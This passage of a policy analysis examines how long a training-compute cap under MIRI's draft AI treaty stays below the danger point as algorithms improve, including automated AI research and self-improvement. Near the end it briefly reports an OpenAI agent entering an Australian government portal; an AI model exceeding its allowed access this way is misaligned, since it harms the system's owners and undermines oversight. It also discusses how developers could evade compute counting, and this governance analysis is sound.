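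Such errors distort an estimate of r more when it is based on a short period. Suppose that the compute needed for some capability falls by a factor of four in six months, or 16× a year. If the later model's count is too low by a factor of ten, the apparent fall is 40× in six months, or 1,600× a year. The same error in a single run at the cap would use up one OOM of the margin once, but in an estimate of r it adds two OOMs to the margin for every year of buffer.

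Random errors don't cancel out in this method either. An estimate that is too low often sets the record for least compute, while one that is too high usually has no effect unless the model is the first to reach a score. Scher corrected the estimates he found to be clearly wrong, but smaller errors could still make progress look faster than it is.

### Allowances and definitions

The two methods of counting a single run's compute rarely differ by more than a factor of two, so subtracting an allowance of 0.3 OOM from the margin would cover most honest mistakes. Inspectors with access to the chips could probably use a smaller allowance.

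Omissions always make the count too low, and developers can make them larger on purpose. An allowance for omissions big enough to cover AlphaGo Zero's self-play would lower a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to less than 2 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which MIRI's monitoring starts. It would also restrict developers who use no self-play, so counting the self-play is the better solution.

Omitting some compute matters less if it affects the cap and the danger point equally, because the margin depends on their ratio. If both counts leave out half the true compute, the error cancels. But a cap gives developers a reason to move work into categories that inspectors don't count. Suppose true compute was twice the official count for the models used to estimate the danger point, but is ten times the count for new runs at the cap. The margin then shrinks by a factor of five, or 0.7 OOM, which is 1.5 years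 at 3× a year.

The simplest protection would be to count all the work the chips do for a project and make developers justify each exception. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method partly because it captures most techniques automatically, but it misses compute on machines the developer doesn't control. Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that auditors can check, including any bought data or outside models. They also want the counting rules updated regularly, perhaps every three to six months. Each update could close a loophole, but it might also change whether a run already under way is legal, so a treaty would have to specify which version applies.

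## Whether a cap would slow the progress that erodes it

All the rates in the earlier sections come from years when AI companies were using more compute every year. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments take compute, so a cap might also slow the progress that erodes its margin. The evidence suggests that a cap near 10²⁴ FLOP would do little to slow that progress by itself, so MIRI proposes restricting the research as well.

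### What 36 innovations cost to develop

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft agreement, estimated how much compute past innovations took. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he read the paper that introduced it, added up the compute for all the models the researchers had trained, and noted the speed of their hardware.

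The experiments in the Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on one machine with eight chips. At the speed MIRI assumes for H100s, 16 of them could repeat all of those experiments in about 42 minutes.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a limit on research compute. About half would still have been possible under a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half under a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

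The table shows how many of the innovations in Barnett's appendix fall under each limit. The last column leaves out 13 that are only faster ways of doing the same calculation, such as better ways to divide the work among many chips. These save time or memory but not FLOP, so they don't use up a margin counted in FLOP.

| Limit on total compute for developing an innovation | Possible, of all 36 | Possible, of the 23 that change the calculation |
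|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 14 | 5 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 18 | 7 |
| 10²² FLOP | 24 | 12 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 | 16 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 36 | 23 |

A strict limit looks more effective in the last column than in Barnett's headline result. A limit of 10²¹ FLOP would have allowed fewer than a third of the innovations that matter for the margin, though those include the Transformer. Every innovation would have been allowed at 10²⁴ FLOP, since the one that needed the most compute, a way of training models to predict several tokens at once, took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP.

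MIRI's cap is also much looser than the limits in the table, because it applies to each training run while the table covers whole research projects. Barnett has in mind a budget for everything a researcher or company computes in a given period, such as 10²¹ FLOP a month.

A cap might start to slow progress later. Among projects that used more than a trivial amount of compute, the amount used per innovation grew by a factor of 2.5 each year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, the median compute per innovation will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and Barnett thinks a limit at that level may slow progress from then on. But researchers may have used more compute partly because they had more. Under a limit, they could run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones early and look for methods that suit small models, which are the methods a developer at the cap would want.

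The catalogue probably understates research compute in other ways. It leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, post-training and whatever companies keep secret. It also gives every innovation the same weight, so half of the innovations may account for much more or much less than half of the progress.

### Gains that appear only in larger runs

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues argue in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) that the most valuable innovations depend on large amounts of compute. They call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little, or even does harm, until training runs get large. They estimated the gains of seven innovations from published results, then tested five of them on small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the method wasted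 compute.

| Method | Type | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20–50× | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | dependent | 7–11× | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones | dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory when the model runs | dependent | about 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
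| Layer normalisation, which keeps the network's internal numbers stable | independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings, which encode word order | independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention, which speeds up the same calculation | independent | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |

Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together gave a 3.5× gain in the smaller model. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware would slow progress but not stop it. Josephson (2025) puts more weight on scale in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an Epoch AI essay about the same research, and suggests that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

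The experiments support this only weakly. The two compute-dependent methods the team tested improved with model size, but neither beat the baseline. The combined gain from the three compute-independent methods fell from 3.5× to 1.8× in the larger model, although their benefits are supposed to hold at every scale. The team tested only two model sizes, one about twice the other, so it is hard to tell whether these changes reflect a trend or an accident of the set-up.

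A scale described as "large" can also be far below a cap. The estimate of at least 20× for the Transformer comes from comparing English-to-French translation runs of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ and 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, both more than 10,000 times smaller than MIRI's cap. Mixture-of-experts models are a better example of a method that needs scale, since Sanderson and colleagues think they help most above 10²³ FLOP, but a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would still allow runs of that size.

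Both publications cite DeepSeek-V3 as a real example of progress on restricted hardware. American export controls kept DeepSeek from buying the best chips. It trained the model in 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours, about 11 times as many, on more powerful H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. That ratio is only a rough measure of DeepSeek's advantage, because the chips and many other details differed.

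Josephson points out that the methods that gave DeepSeek its largest gains work best at scale, so hardware controls should still hinder such discoveries. DeepSeek's chief executive has also said that the company's problem was the chip bans rather than a lack of money.

MIRI's cap would have banned DeepSeek's final training run, which used roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But Barnett's appendix gives 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP for all the experiments behind DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design and 1.6 × 10²³ for those behind its new attention method. The company could have developed both under the cap and used them in a smaller model.

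### Inventing a method and finding out that it works

Barnett and Sanderson's team mostly measure different things. Barnett counts the compute used in the paper that introduced a method, and warns that proving the method at scale may take much more. Sanderson and colleagues classify a method by the scale at which its main benefits appear, and say that researchers may well discover it in smaller experiments. The Transformer can therefore be compute-dependent even if inventing it took little compute.

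The main disagreement is whether small experiments can show researchers which methods will work well in large runs. Tom Davidson, one of the researchers who introduced the compute-equivalent gain, thinks researchers may be able to extrapolate from small experiments. He notes that progress has not slowed even though the world can do fewer frontier runs as those runs grow. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal which methods benefit from scale.

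For a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, it may not matter who is right. At MIRI's assumed speed, 100 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP in a month, so even the mid-sized experiments that Josephson considers necessary would fit under the cap. A developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP also wouldn't need to know how a method performs at 10²⁶, except to plan an illegal run. The cap would stop gains from growing with the size of the run, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments, but developers could still find and test new methods for runs of the permitted size.

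A cap on single runs could even leave more compute for research. The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 would be enough for 500 experiments, each as large as MIRI's cap allows. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses two models to estimate whether AI companies can replace research compute with more researchers, based on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The models estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two. If it is above 1, more researchers can largely make up for a shortage of compute, and if it is 0, they can't make up for it at all.

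In the model where total research compute matters, the elasticity is 2.6. In the other, where the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models matters, the elasticity is about 0. The data are too limited to show which is right, because there are only 27 observations and the researchers had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. *What if automating AI R&amp;D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds it unclear whether experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest runs.

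Neither model predicts that MIRI's cap alone would slow research, though. In the first, a cap on run size leaves total research compute unchanged. In the second, the cap greatly reduces the compute needed for full-sized experiments, so companies could run many more of them. Research would slow if companies bought fewer chips because they could no longer sell ever larger models, but this indirect effect is hard to predict.

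### Restricting the research itself

MIRI doesn't rely on the cap to slow progress. Scher and colleagues argue that if training compute is limited and algorithms are not, AI will keep improving through algorithms. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so does the size of the smallest cluster that inspectors have to watch. A limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and about one after two and a half. Eventually inspectors would have to watch ordinary home computers, which MIRI considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

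Steady progress at least gives some warning, but MIRI also worries about sudden jumps like the Transformer, and about entirely different approaches to AI that might need far less compute.

Its draft would restrict four kinds of research:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of spreading training across many small sites, or of otherwise evading the limits
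- better manufacturing of AI chips
- more powerful or more efficient chip designs

An international body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Countries could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal.

To enforce this, inspectors would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track where they were employed and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They would also check that training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP used only approved methods, such as those on a published list. An unfamiliar method in such a run would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

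The list of approved methods would protect the margin more directly than any other part of the plan, because it would keep new inventions out of the largest legal runs. But it wouldn't prevent the inventions. Two thirds of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took less than 10²² FLOP in total, so their inventors could have done all the work without being monitored. The list would also exclude harmless improvements until the international body approved them.

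One of the main objections is the harm a cap would do. MIRI concedes that its agreement would give up beneficial AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. It argues that racing towards superintelligence poses greater risks, including a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

Another objection is scientific freedom. MIRI calls research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but cites several precedents. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar agreed to forgo certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Under a 1946 American law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private company. It is still unclear whether that rule is compatible with the constitutional right to free speech, and the government dropped a 1979 case that might have settled the question. MIRI also cites American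 export rules that held back private work on cryptography, but these lasted only until 1996. The Asilomar guidelines depended on scientists who shared the concern, and many AI researchers may not.

Verification may be the hardest problem. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments that don't let inspectors into military data centres probably won't let them into classified research programmes either, and an honest government would then have no way to prove that it had no such programme. Controls on people would also achieve much less if AI systems did the research. The main advantage is that few people can do this work (Scher and colleagues estimate thousands or tens of thousands), so rivals might notice if leading researchers disappeared into a secret project.

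Barnett (2026) says governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. That seems too pessimistic if the margin is large. Even with progress of 60× a year, the highest rate he cites, a margin of two orders of magnitude would last 13 months, and at 3× a year it would last more than four years. His claim fits a cap set only slightly below the danger point.

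### How much longer two orders of magnitude would last

The table shows how slower progress would affect a cap set 100 times below the danger point. "Half the pace" means progress uses up half as many OOMs a year, so 3× a year becomes about 1.7× and 10× becomes about 3.2×.

| Progress before the restrictions | Buffer if it continues | Buffer at half the pace | If it stops at once | Margin left if it stops after two years |
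|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | no limit | 1.05 OOMs |
| 10× a year | 2.0 years | 4.0 years | no limit | none |
| 60× a year | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | no limit | none |

Whitfill and colleagues give one reason why progress might halve. They assume that algorithms improve according to

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the efficiency gained so far, E is the compute used for experiments and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. After a while, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If compute for experiments grows half as fast, progress also runs at half the pace. When the researchers add human labour to the model, the slowdown is smaller unless the number of researchers also grows more slowly.

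The same equation shows what would happen if experimental compute stopped growing but did not shrink. Progress would slow down gradually as ideas got harder to find. If it starts at 3× a year, a two-OOM margin lasts

t = (100^β − 1) / (β × ln 3)

This is 7.9 years if β is 0.25, 16 years if it is 0.5 and 90 years if it is 1 (these values of β are only examples). A government that wanted this effect would have to limit the total compute available for AI research, which a cap on single runs does not do. MIRI's draft might have some of this effect because it would stop the development of better chips, though it would let factories keep making existing ones.

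A two-OOM margin would support the halt of several decades that MIRI has in mind only if progress nearly stopped. For the margin to last 20 years, methods could improve by no more than 1.26× a year, about a fifth of the historical pace measured in OOMs. One secret invention as valuable as the Transformer, which Ho and colleagues estimate was worth 7.2×, would use up almost nine of those years.

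## Forecasts of future progress and the margin they call for

Historical rates of progress show how fast a margin would have shrunk in the past. Forecasts for the years when a cap will be in force have to come from expert judgement or from a model of how research works. Both leave such a wide range of plausible rates that the right margin depends heavily on how much risk a government will accept.

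### A best guess of 10× a year

Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's February 2026 post on algorithmic progress, thinks the training compute needed for a given capability is falling by about 10× a year. His 80% interval runs from 2× to 50×, so he sees a 10% chance that the rate is below 2× and a 10% chance that it is above 50×.

Ho reached these numbers by judgment rather than calculation. He collected the published estimates for pre-training, whose error bars together run from about 1.1× to 300× a year, and concluded only that progress is "several times per year". His 10× figure also counts post-training. He made a small allowance for developers who tune their models to popular tests, and says his guess might change from day to day.

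Ho's guess draws on the same studies as the earlier sections, so it is not independent evidence. Its advantage is that Ho tried to allow for sources of error that the studies' own intervals leave out, such as differences between developers. The guess is for the present rate, so using it for the next few years assumes that the rate will hold.

| Progress | Margin for a three-year buffer | Margin for a ten-year buffer | How long three OOMs last |
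|---|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 0.9 OOM | 3.0 OOMs | 10 years |
| 10× a year | 3.0 OOMs | 10 OOMs | 3 years |
| 50× a year | 5.1 OOMs | 17 OOMs | 1.8 years |

With a hypothetical danger point of 10²⁸ FLOP and a three-year buffer, the cap would be about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP if progress is 2× a year, 10²⁵ at 10× and 8 × 10²² at 50×. The highest cap would allow larger runs than Grok 4's, and the lowest is a twelfth of MIRI's cap. Scher's interval also starts at 2× a year but reaches 200×, at which a three-year buffer would put the cap 6.9 orders of magnitude below the danger point.

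### Why an average is the wrong target

It may seem natural to design for the average case, but there are several averages. Suppose that 2×, 10× and 50× are equally likely and the margin is three OOMs:

- The average of the three multiples is about 21× a year, which gives a buffer of 2.3 years.
- The average number of OOMs used up per year is 1.0, which gives three years.
- The average of the three buffers is 4.9 years.

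The last figure, 4.9 years, is high because the slow case contributes ten years to it. In the fast case the margin is gone after 1.8 years, so a government that wanted three years and relied on the 4.9 figure would fall well short in one case out of three.

The uncertainty doesn't average out over time either, because Ho's interval mostly reflects doubt about the rate of progress itself, not random variation from year to year. Slow years would partly make up for fast ones if the variation were random, but if the true rate is 50× a year, progress may be that fast every year.

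A better approach is to decide how likely the margin should be to last, then plan for the corresponding rate. Ho's interval makes this easy to illustrate because it runs from a fifth of 10× to five times 10×. A bell curve for the OOMs used up per year, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.55, reproduces it.

| Chance that the margin lasts | Rate to plan for | Margin for a three-year buffer |
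|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10× a year | 3.0 OOMs |
| 80% | 29× | 4.4 OOMs |
| 90% | 50× | 5.1 OOMs |
| 95% | 79× | 5.7 OOMs |
| 99% | about 190× | 6.8 OOMs |

The last two rows depend on the shape of the curve beyond the range Ho gave, so they are much less reliable. Even the 90% row leaves a one-in-ten chance that the margin runs out early.

The right row depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Suppose that each OOM of unnecessary margin costs one unit, in useful AI that nobody may build, and each missing OOM costs k units of harm. It is worth lowering the cap a little further as long as k times the chance that the extra margin will be necessary exceeds the chance that it won't. The best margin is therefore one that fails with probability

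1 / (k + 1)

If both errors are equally bad, k is 1 and the median is the right choice. If a missing OOM is nine times as bad as a surplus one, the margin should be large enough to last with 90% probability, and if it is 99 times as bad, with 99% probability. People who expect extinction if the margin runs out would set k far higher. The answer then depends almost entirely on the unreliable end of the curve, and shortening the buffer and revising the cap earlier may work better than adding another OOM. Halving the buffer halves every figure in the table's last column.

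The same approach can account for uncertainty about the danger point. Suppose an 80% interval for the danger point extends one OOM in each direction. If the errors are independent, their spreads combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, and raising the margin from 5.1 to 5.3 OOMs is enough to keep a 90% chance of lasting three years. Adding the full OOM would give 6.1, which is larger than needed because it allows for both errors being large and unfavorable at once.

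This assumes that the experts' ranges are wide enough, and they may not be. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15× to 1.3× in 2026. METR has since measured a much larger acceleration at Anthropic.

### What happens if AI does the research

AI systems that do AI research could push progress beyond any historical rate. A cap on new training runs wouldn't prevent this, because existing models could do the research. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If efficiency quadruples, for example, the returns are 2. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, the equivalent is λ/β, with research effort in place of compute for experiments.

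The returns matter because AI researchers multiply as efficiency improves. Suppose AI does all the research and each doubling of efficiency also doubles the amount of research it can do:

- If the returns are 0.5, the next doubling of efficiency takes four times as much effort as the last one. With twice the workforce, it takes twice as long, so progress slows down.
- If the returns are 1, the next doubling takes twice the effort and the same time.
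- If the returns are 2, the next doubling takes only 1.4 times the effort. With twice the workforce, it takes 71% as long, and the one after that is faster still.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts the returns between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting for limited compute. Its model starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In the model, software progress jumps to 2–32 times its 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8, before the feedback begins. If the earlier pace was one OOM a year, a three-OOM margin would last 18 months at 2 times that pace, four and a half months at 8 times and five weeks at 32 times.

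Forethought estimates a probability of about 60% that at least three years of overall AI progress would happen in less than a year, and about 20% that ten years of progress would happen in one. It equates three years of progress with a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which would use up a three-OOM margin. These estimates assume full automation and no pauses for safety checks, and Forethought says readers shouldn't trust the exact numbers.

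The model includes a limit, since software can't improve forever. Forethought guesses that this limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the starting point. In principle, a cap could be low enough to be safe even with perfect software. If the danger point is 10²⁸ FLOP and software is already at that starting point, such a cap would be between 10²² FLOP, where MIRI's monitoring begins, and 10¹² FLOP, which an H100 performs in about a millisecond.

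### The case for a compute bottleneck

Ho thinks such an explosion is less likely than he did before he reviewed the evidence. Earlier estimates of the returns assumed progress of 3× a year, so his higher rate would raise them. But they also credited researchers with gains that may have come from using a few inventions in ever larger runs. If so, more researchers with the same training compute would achieve less than the historical record implies. He still sees about a 15% chance of five OOMs of software progress in a single year, which would use up almost all of the 90% margin for three years.

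A cap makes this bottleneck tighter by fixing the size of training runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² however much research anyone does. In such a world, a capped run might never reach the danger point.

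But they also see why the real world may differ. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because companies were paying for large runs. Under a lasting limit, people or AI systems could look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

Bottlenecks can also arise within the research. AI is likely to help most where a computer can check the result quickly, such as in speeding up a calculation, and less with a new model design that takes a long training run to test. Suppose two steps each use half of the training compute and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing. Total efficiency would only double, a gain of 0.3 OOM, and after that spurt progress would slow until someone improved the other step.

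Some evidence for this comes from a contest to train a small language model faster. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents found cheap improvements at first but mostly stopped finding them after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and its returns fell much more slowly.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026, according to the company's own R&D Automation Index. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully on its own in any area that Anthropic measured.

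If AI made that 26% of the work instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, if people use the time they save to check AI's work.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic believed AI had significantly sped up its research, but didn't yet believe AI had doubled its pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

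The strongest evidence of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for the assessment, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that share uncertain.

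This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in August. If 80% of the acceleration came from AI, the pace without AI's added help would have been about 1.2 times the old pace. That help would then have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6, which is less than a doubling.

A margin may run out faster than the finding of a 1.9-fold speed-up suggests, because capability grows through larger training runs as well as better methods. Suppose each contributed half of the earlier growth, as Forethought assumes, and the contribution from larger runs continued at the same speed. Progress from better methods must then have sped up 2.8-fold to produce the 1.9-fold speed-up overall. If methods had been using up one OOM of the margin a year, they would now use up 2.8 OOMs a year, and a three-OOM margin would last 13 months instead of three years.

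There are good reasons to treat that number as a warning rather than a measurement. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports a wider range for the acceleration, from 1.3 to 3, which would change the 13 months to between seven months and just under two years. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It added that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine the case properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster.

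Staff surveys give far higher numbers. Employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. But METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey at the company for its small sample, its framing, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

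Faster progress could level off or keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's capability index to derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Their estimate implies that a tenfold gain in training efficiency is worth about 15 points on the index. They put the returns to research at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. The acceleration sustains itself if those 15 points make research effort at least ten times as productive, which requires a gain of about 15% per point.

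The researchers estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff said in a survey that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point, compounded. The researchers consider the staff's fourfold figure very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026 but was getting stronger.

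That conclusion depends on the rate of progress, which is what the calculation is meant to predict. Using Ho's 10× a year instead of 3×, with the same growth in research inputs, gives returns of 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, which is below the estimated 9%. But research inputs have probably grown faster lately, which would lower the returns. OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. There is too little data to rule out either answer.

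A government may not be able to wait until progress visibly speeds up, either. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares two effects of a small gain in AI's research ability: how much it raises later research productivity, and how much harder it makes the next gain. If the first effect is larger, gains grow from one development cycle to the next. This growth can begin before anyone sees faster progress, and heavy spending can produce fast progress without it. It can also start when gains spread between companies, even if no single company could sustain it alone, so inspecting each company separately might miss it.

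However, the length of a development cycle limits how fast the gains can grow. In Burtsev's model, if each gain produces a gain twice as large in the next cycle, and a cycle takes six months, the amplification can't double more often than every six months, no matter how much compute the company adds.

### A margin under accelerating progress

If progress starts at g OOMs a year and its rate doubles every year, the margin used up after t years is g × (2ᵗ − 1) / ln 2. A margin of m therefore lasts

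t = log₂(1 + m × ln 2 / g)

With three OOMs and a starting rate of one OOM a year, this gives 1.6 years instead of three. The rate would rise from 10× a year at the start to 100× a year twelve months later.

| Starting rate | Three OOMs last, at a steady rate | Three OOMs last, if the rate doubles yearly | Three years need, at a steady rate | Three years need, if the rate doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
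| 2× a year | 10 years | 3.0 years | 0.9 OOM | 3.0 OOMs |
| 10× a year | 3.0 years | 1.6 years | 3.0 OOMs | 10 OOMs |
| 50× a year | 1.8 years | 1.2 years | 5.1 OOMs | 17 OOMs |

Extra margin adds little time under these conditions. At the middle rate, widening the margin from three OOMs to six gives only nine more months. A five-year buffer would take 45 OOMs, which is more than any cap could provide and far beyond Forethought's limit on software. Unless the acceleration ends by itself within a few years, something other than the margin has to stop it, such as restrictions on automated research.

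How much weight to give this scenario is a matter of judgement. In an August 2025 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave 8%. The survey predates METR's measurements. A government that wants 90% confidence accepts only a 10% risk, so it can't ignore a 20% chance, and an 8% chance would use up most of that risk.

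### Sudden jumps

Progress can also come in sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study estimated that the Transformer made training 7.2× more compute-efficient, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A similar invention would shorten the time a margin of three orders of magnitude lasts from 6.3 years to 4.5 if efficiency otherwise improves 3× a year, and from 3.0 years to 2.1 at 10× a year. If Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation is right and the Transformer's gain was 352× at the size of 2023 training runs, an invention that large would leave 11 months at 3× a year and five months at 10×.

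A forecast that assumes a steady rate hides this risk by averaging it over time. Suppose one such jump of 0.86 OOM occurs per decade on average. The averaged forecast takes 0.26 OOM off the margin over three years, but the actual loss from jumps is either zero or at least 0.86 OOM. If the timing is random, the chance of at least one jump in three years is 26%. Because that is more than 10%, a margin meant to last three years with 90% probability has to allow for a jump, although a plan for the median case could leave jumps out.

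If the buffer includes a separate allowance for jumps, the base rate of progress should exclude them so they aren't counted twice. The Transformer accounts for about a fifth of the progress in the 2024 study, and without it the rate is 2.2× a year. At that rate plus one full jump, a three-year buffer needs about 1.9 OOMs, compared with 1.3 at the study's average rate.

At a steady 3× a year, progress would use up a margin of 0.86 orders of magnitude (OOM) in about 22 months. But another invention like the Transformer would eliminate that margin as soon as a developer used the invention in a training run at the cap. A cautious rule would therefore reserve the last OOM for such jumps and exclude it when calculating how many years the margin will last.

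AI research may speed up ordinary improvements more than it brings jumps forward, since new designs are slow and costly to test. But the models are weakest at forecasting jumps. Forethought's simulation assumes smooth trends and leaves out the possibility of a radically new approach or a sudden end to progress, so it understates how far the outcome could differ from its central forecast in either direction.

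## How long it takes to notice danger and lower a cap

Governments can keep a cap below a falling danger point by lowering the cap, but this takes time. Someone has to notice that methods have improved, governments have to agree on a new number, and inspectors have to enforce it. The margin has to last that long, so by the formula for the time buffer it must be at least

m = L × log₁₀(r)

where L is the detection-and-revision lag in years.

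Suppose officials review the cap once a year and need six months to change it. If a dangerous new method appears the day after a review, 18 months pass before a lower cap applies. To cover that lag, the margin has to be 0.7 OOM at 3× a year (a cap about 5 times below the danger point), 1.5 OOM at 10× (about 32 times) and 2.7 OOM at 60× (about 460 times). New methods would appear on average halfway between reviews, so the average lag would be a year, but a margin based on that average would be too small about half the time.

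Some margin must also remain when the warning comes, because lowering the cap does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists. Governments would then have to control how people run AI, which Scher and colleagues say takes more invasive measures. Officials therefore need a warning level somewhat below the danger point. Anthropic's first safety policy set its warning level 6× below the danger point in effective compute. Under a cap, a 6× gap would give officials about 20 months to notice the danger and lower the cap if effective compute grew 3× a year, nine months if it grew 10× and five months if it grew 60×.

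### How long detection takes

METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 but didn't publish the result until May. At 10× a year, two months of progress uses up 0.17 OOM of the margin. The bigger problem may be that METR could give only a lower bound for the model's time horizon. A regulator can't work out how fast capability is rising if the latest measurement is only a minimum.

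In the other case, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in September. With growth of 10× a year, those three months would use up 0.25 OOM of the margin below the danger point.

These lags are in testing and incident reporting, and neither case shows how long it takes to recognise a catastrophic capability. Treaty inspectors with access to the models also wouldn't have to wait for METR to publish.

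Recognising a catastrophic capability could take much longer, because people can dispute the evidence. MIRI says current tests predict real-world behaviour poorly, often fail to bring out everything a model can do, and neglect how models interact with the world. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, adds that testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon requires rare expertise and sensitive information.

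A warning level based on test scores could also fail if ability jumps abruptly. In the same article's example, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

A low cap makes detection easier in one respect. MIRI's cap is below the training compute of many existing models, so the best new legal models would at first only be catching up with models already in use. By then, testers could have studied the older models' abilities for years. The delay in noticing danger and lowering the cap matters more once new legal models surpass the old ones.

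MIRI's draft would also let its technical body test any model from a declared run, including every legal run above 10²² FLOP, to see what a given amount of compute now produces. The results would help the body decide whether to revise the limits. Scher and colleagues also want it to watch for better ways of prompting old models. The body would probably notice open progress sooner as a result, but it couldn't test a model that someone had kept secret.

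### Who can change the number

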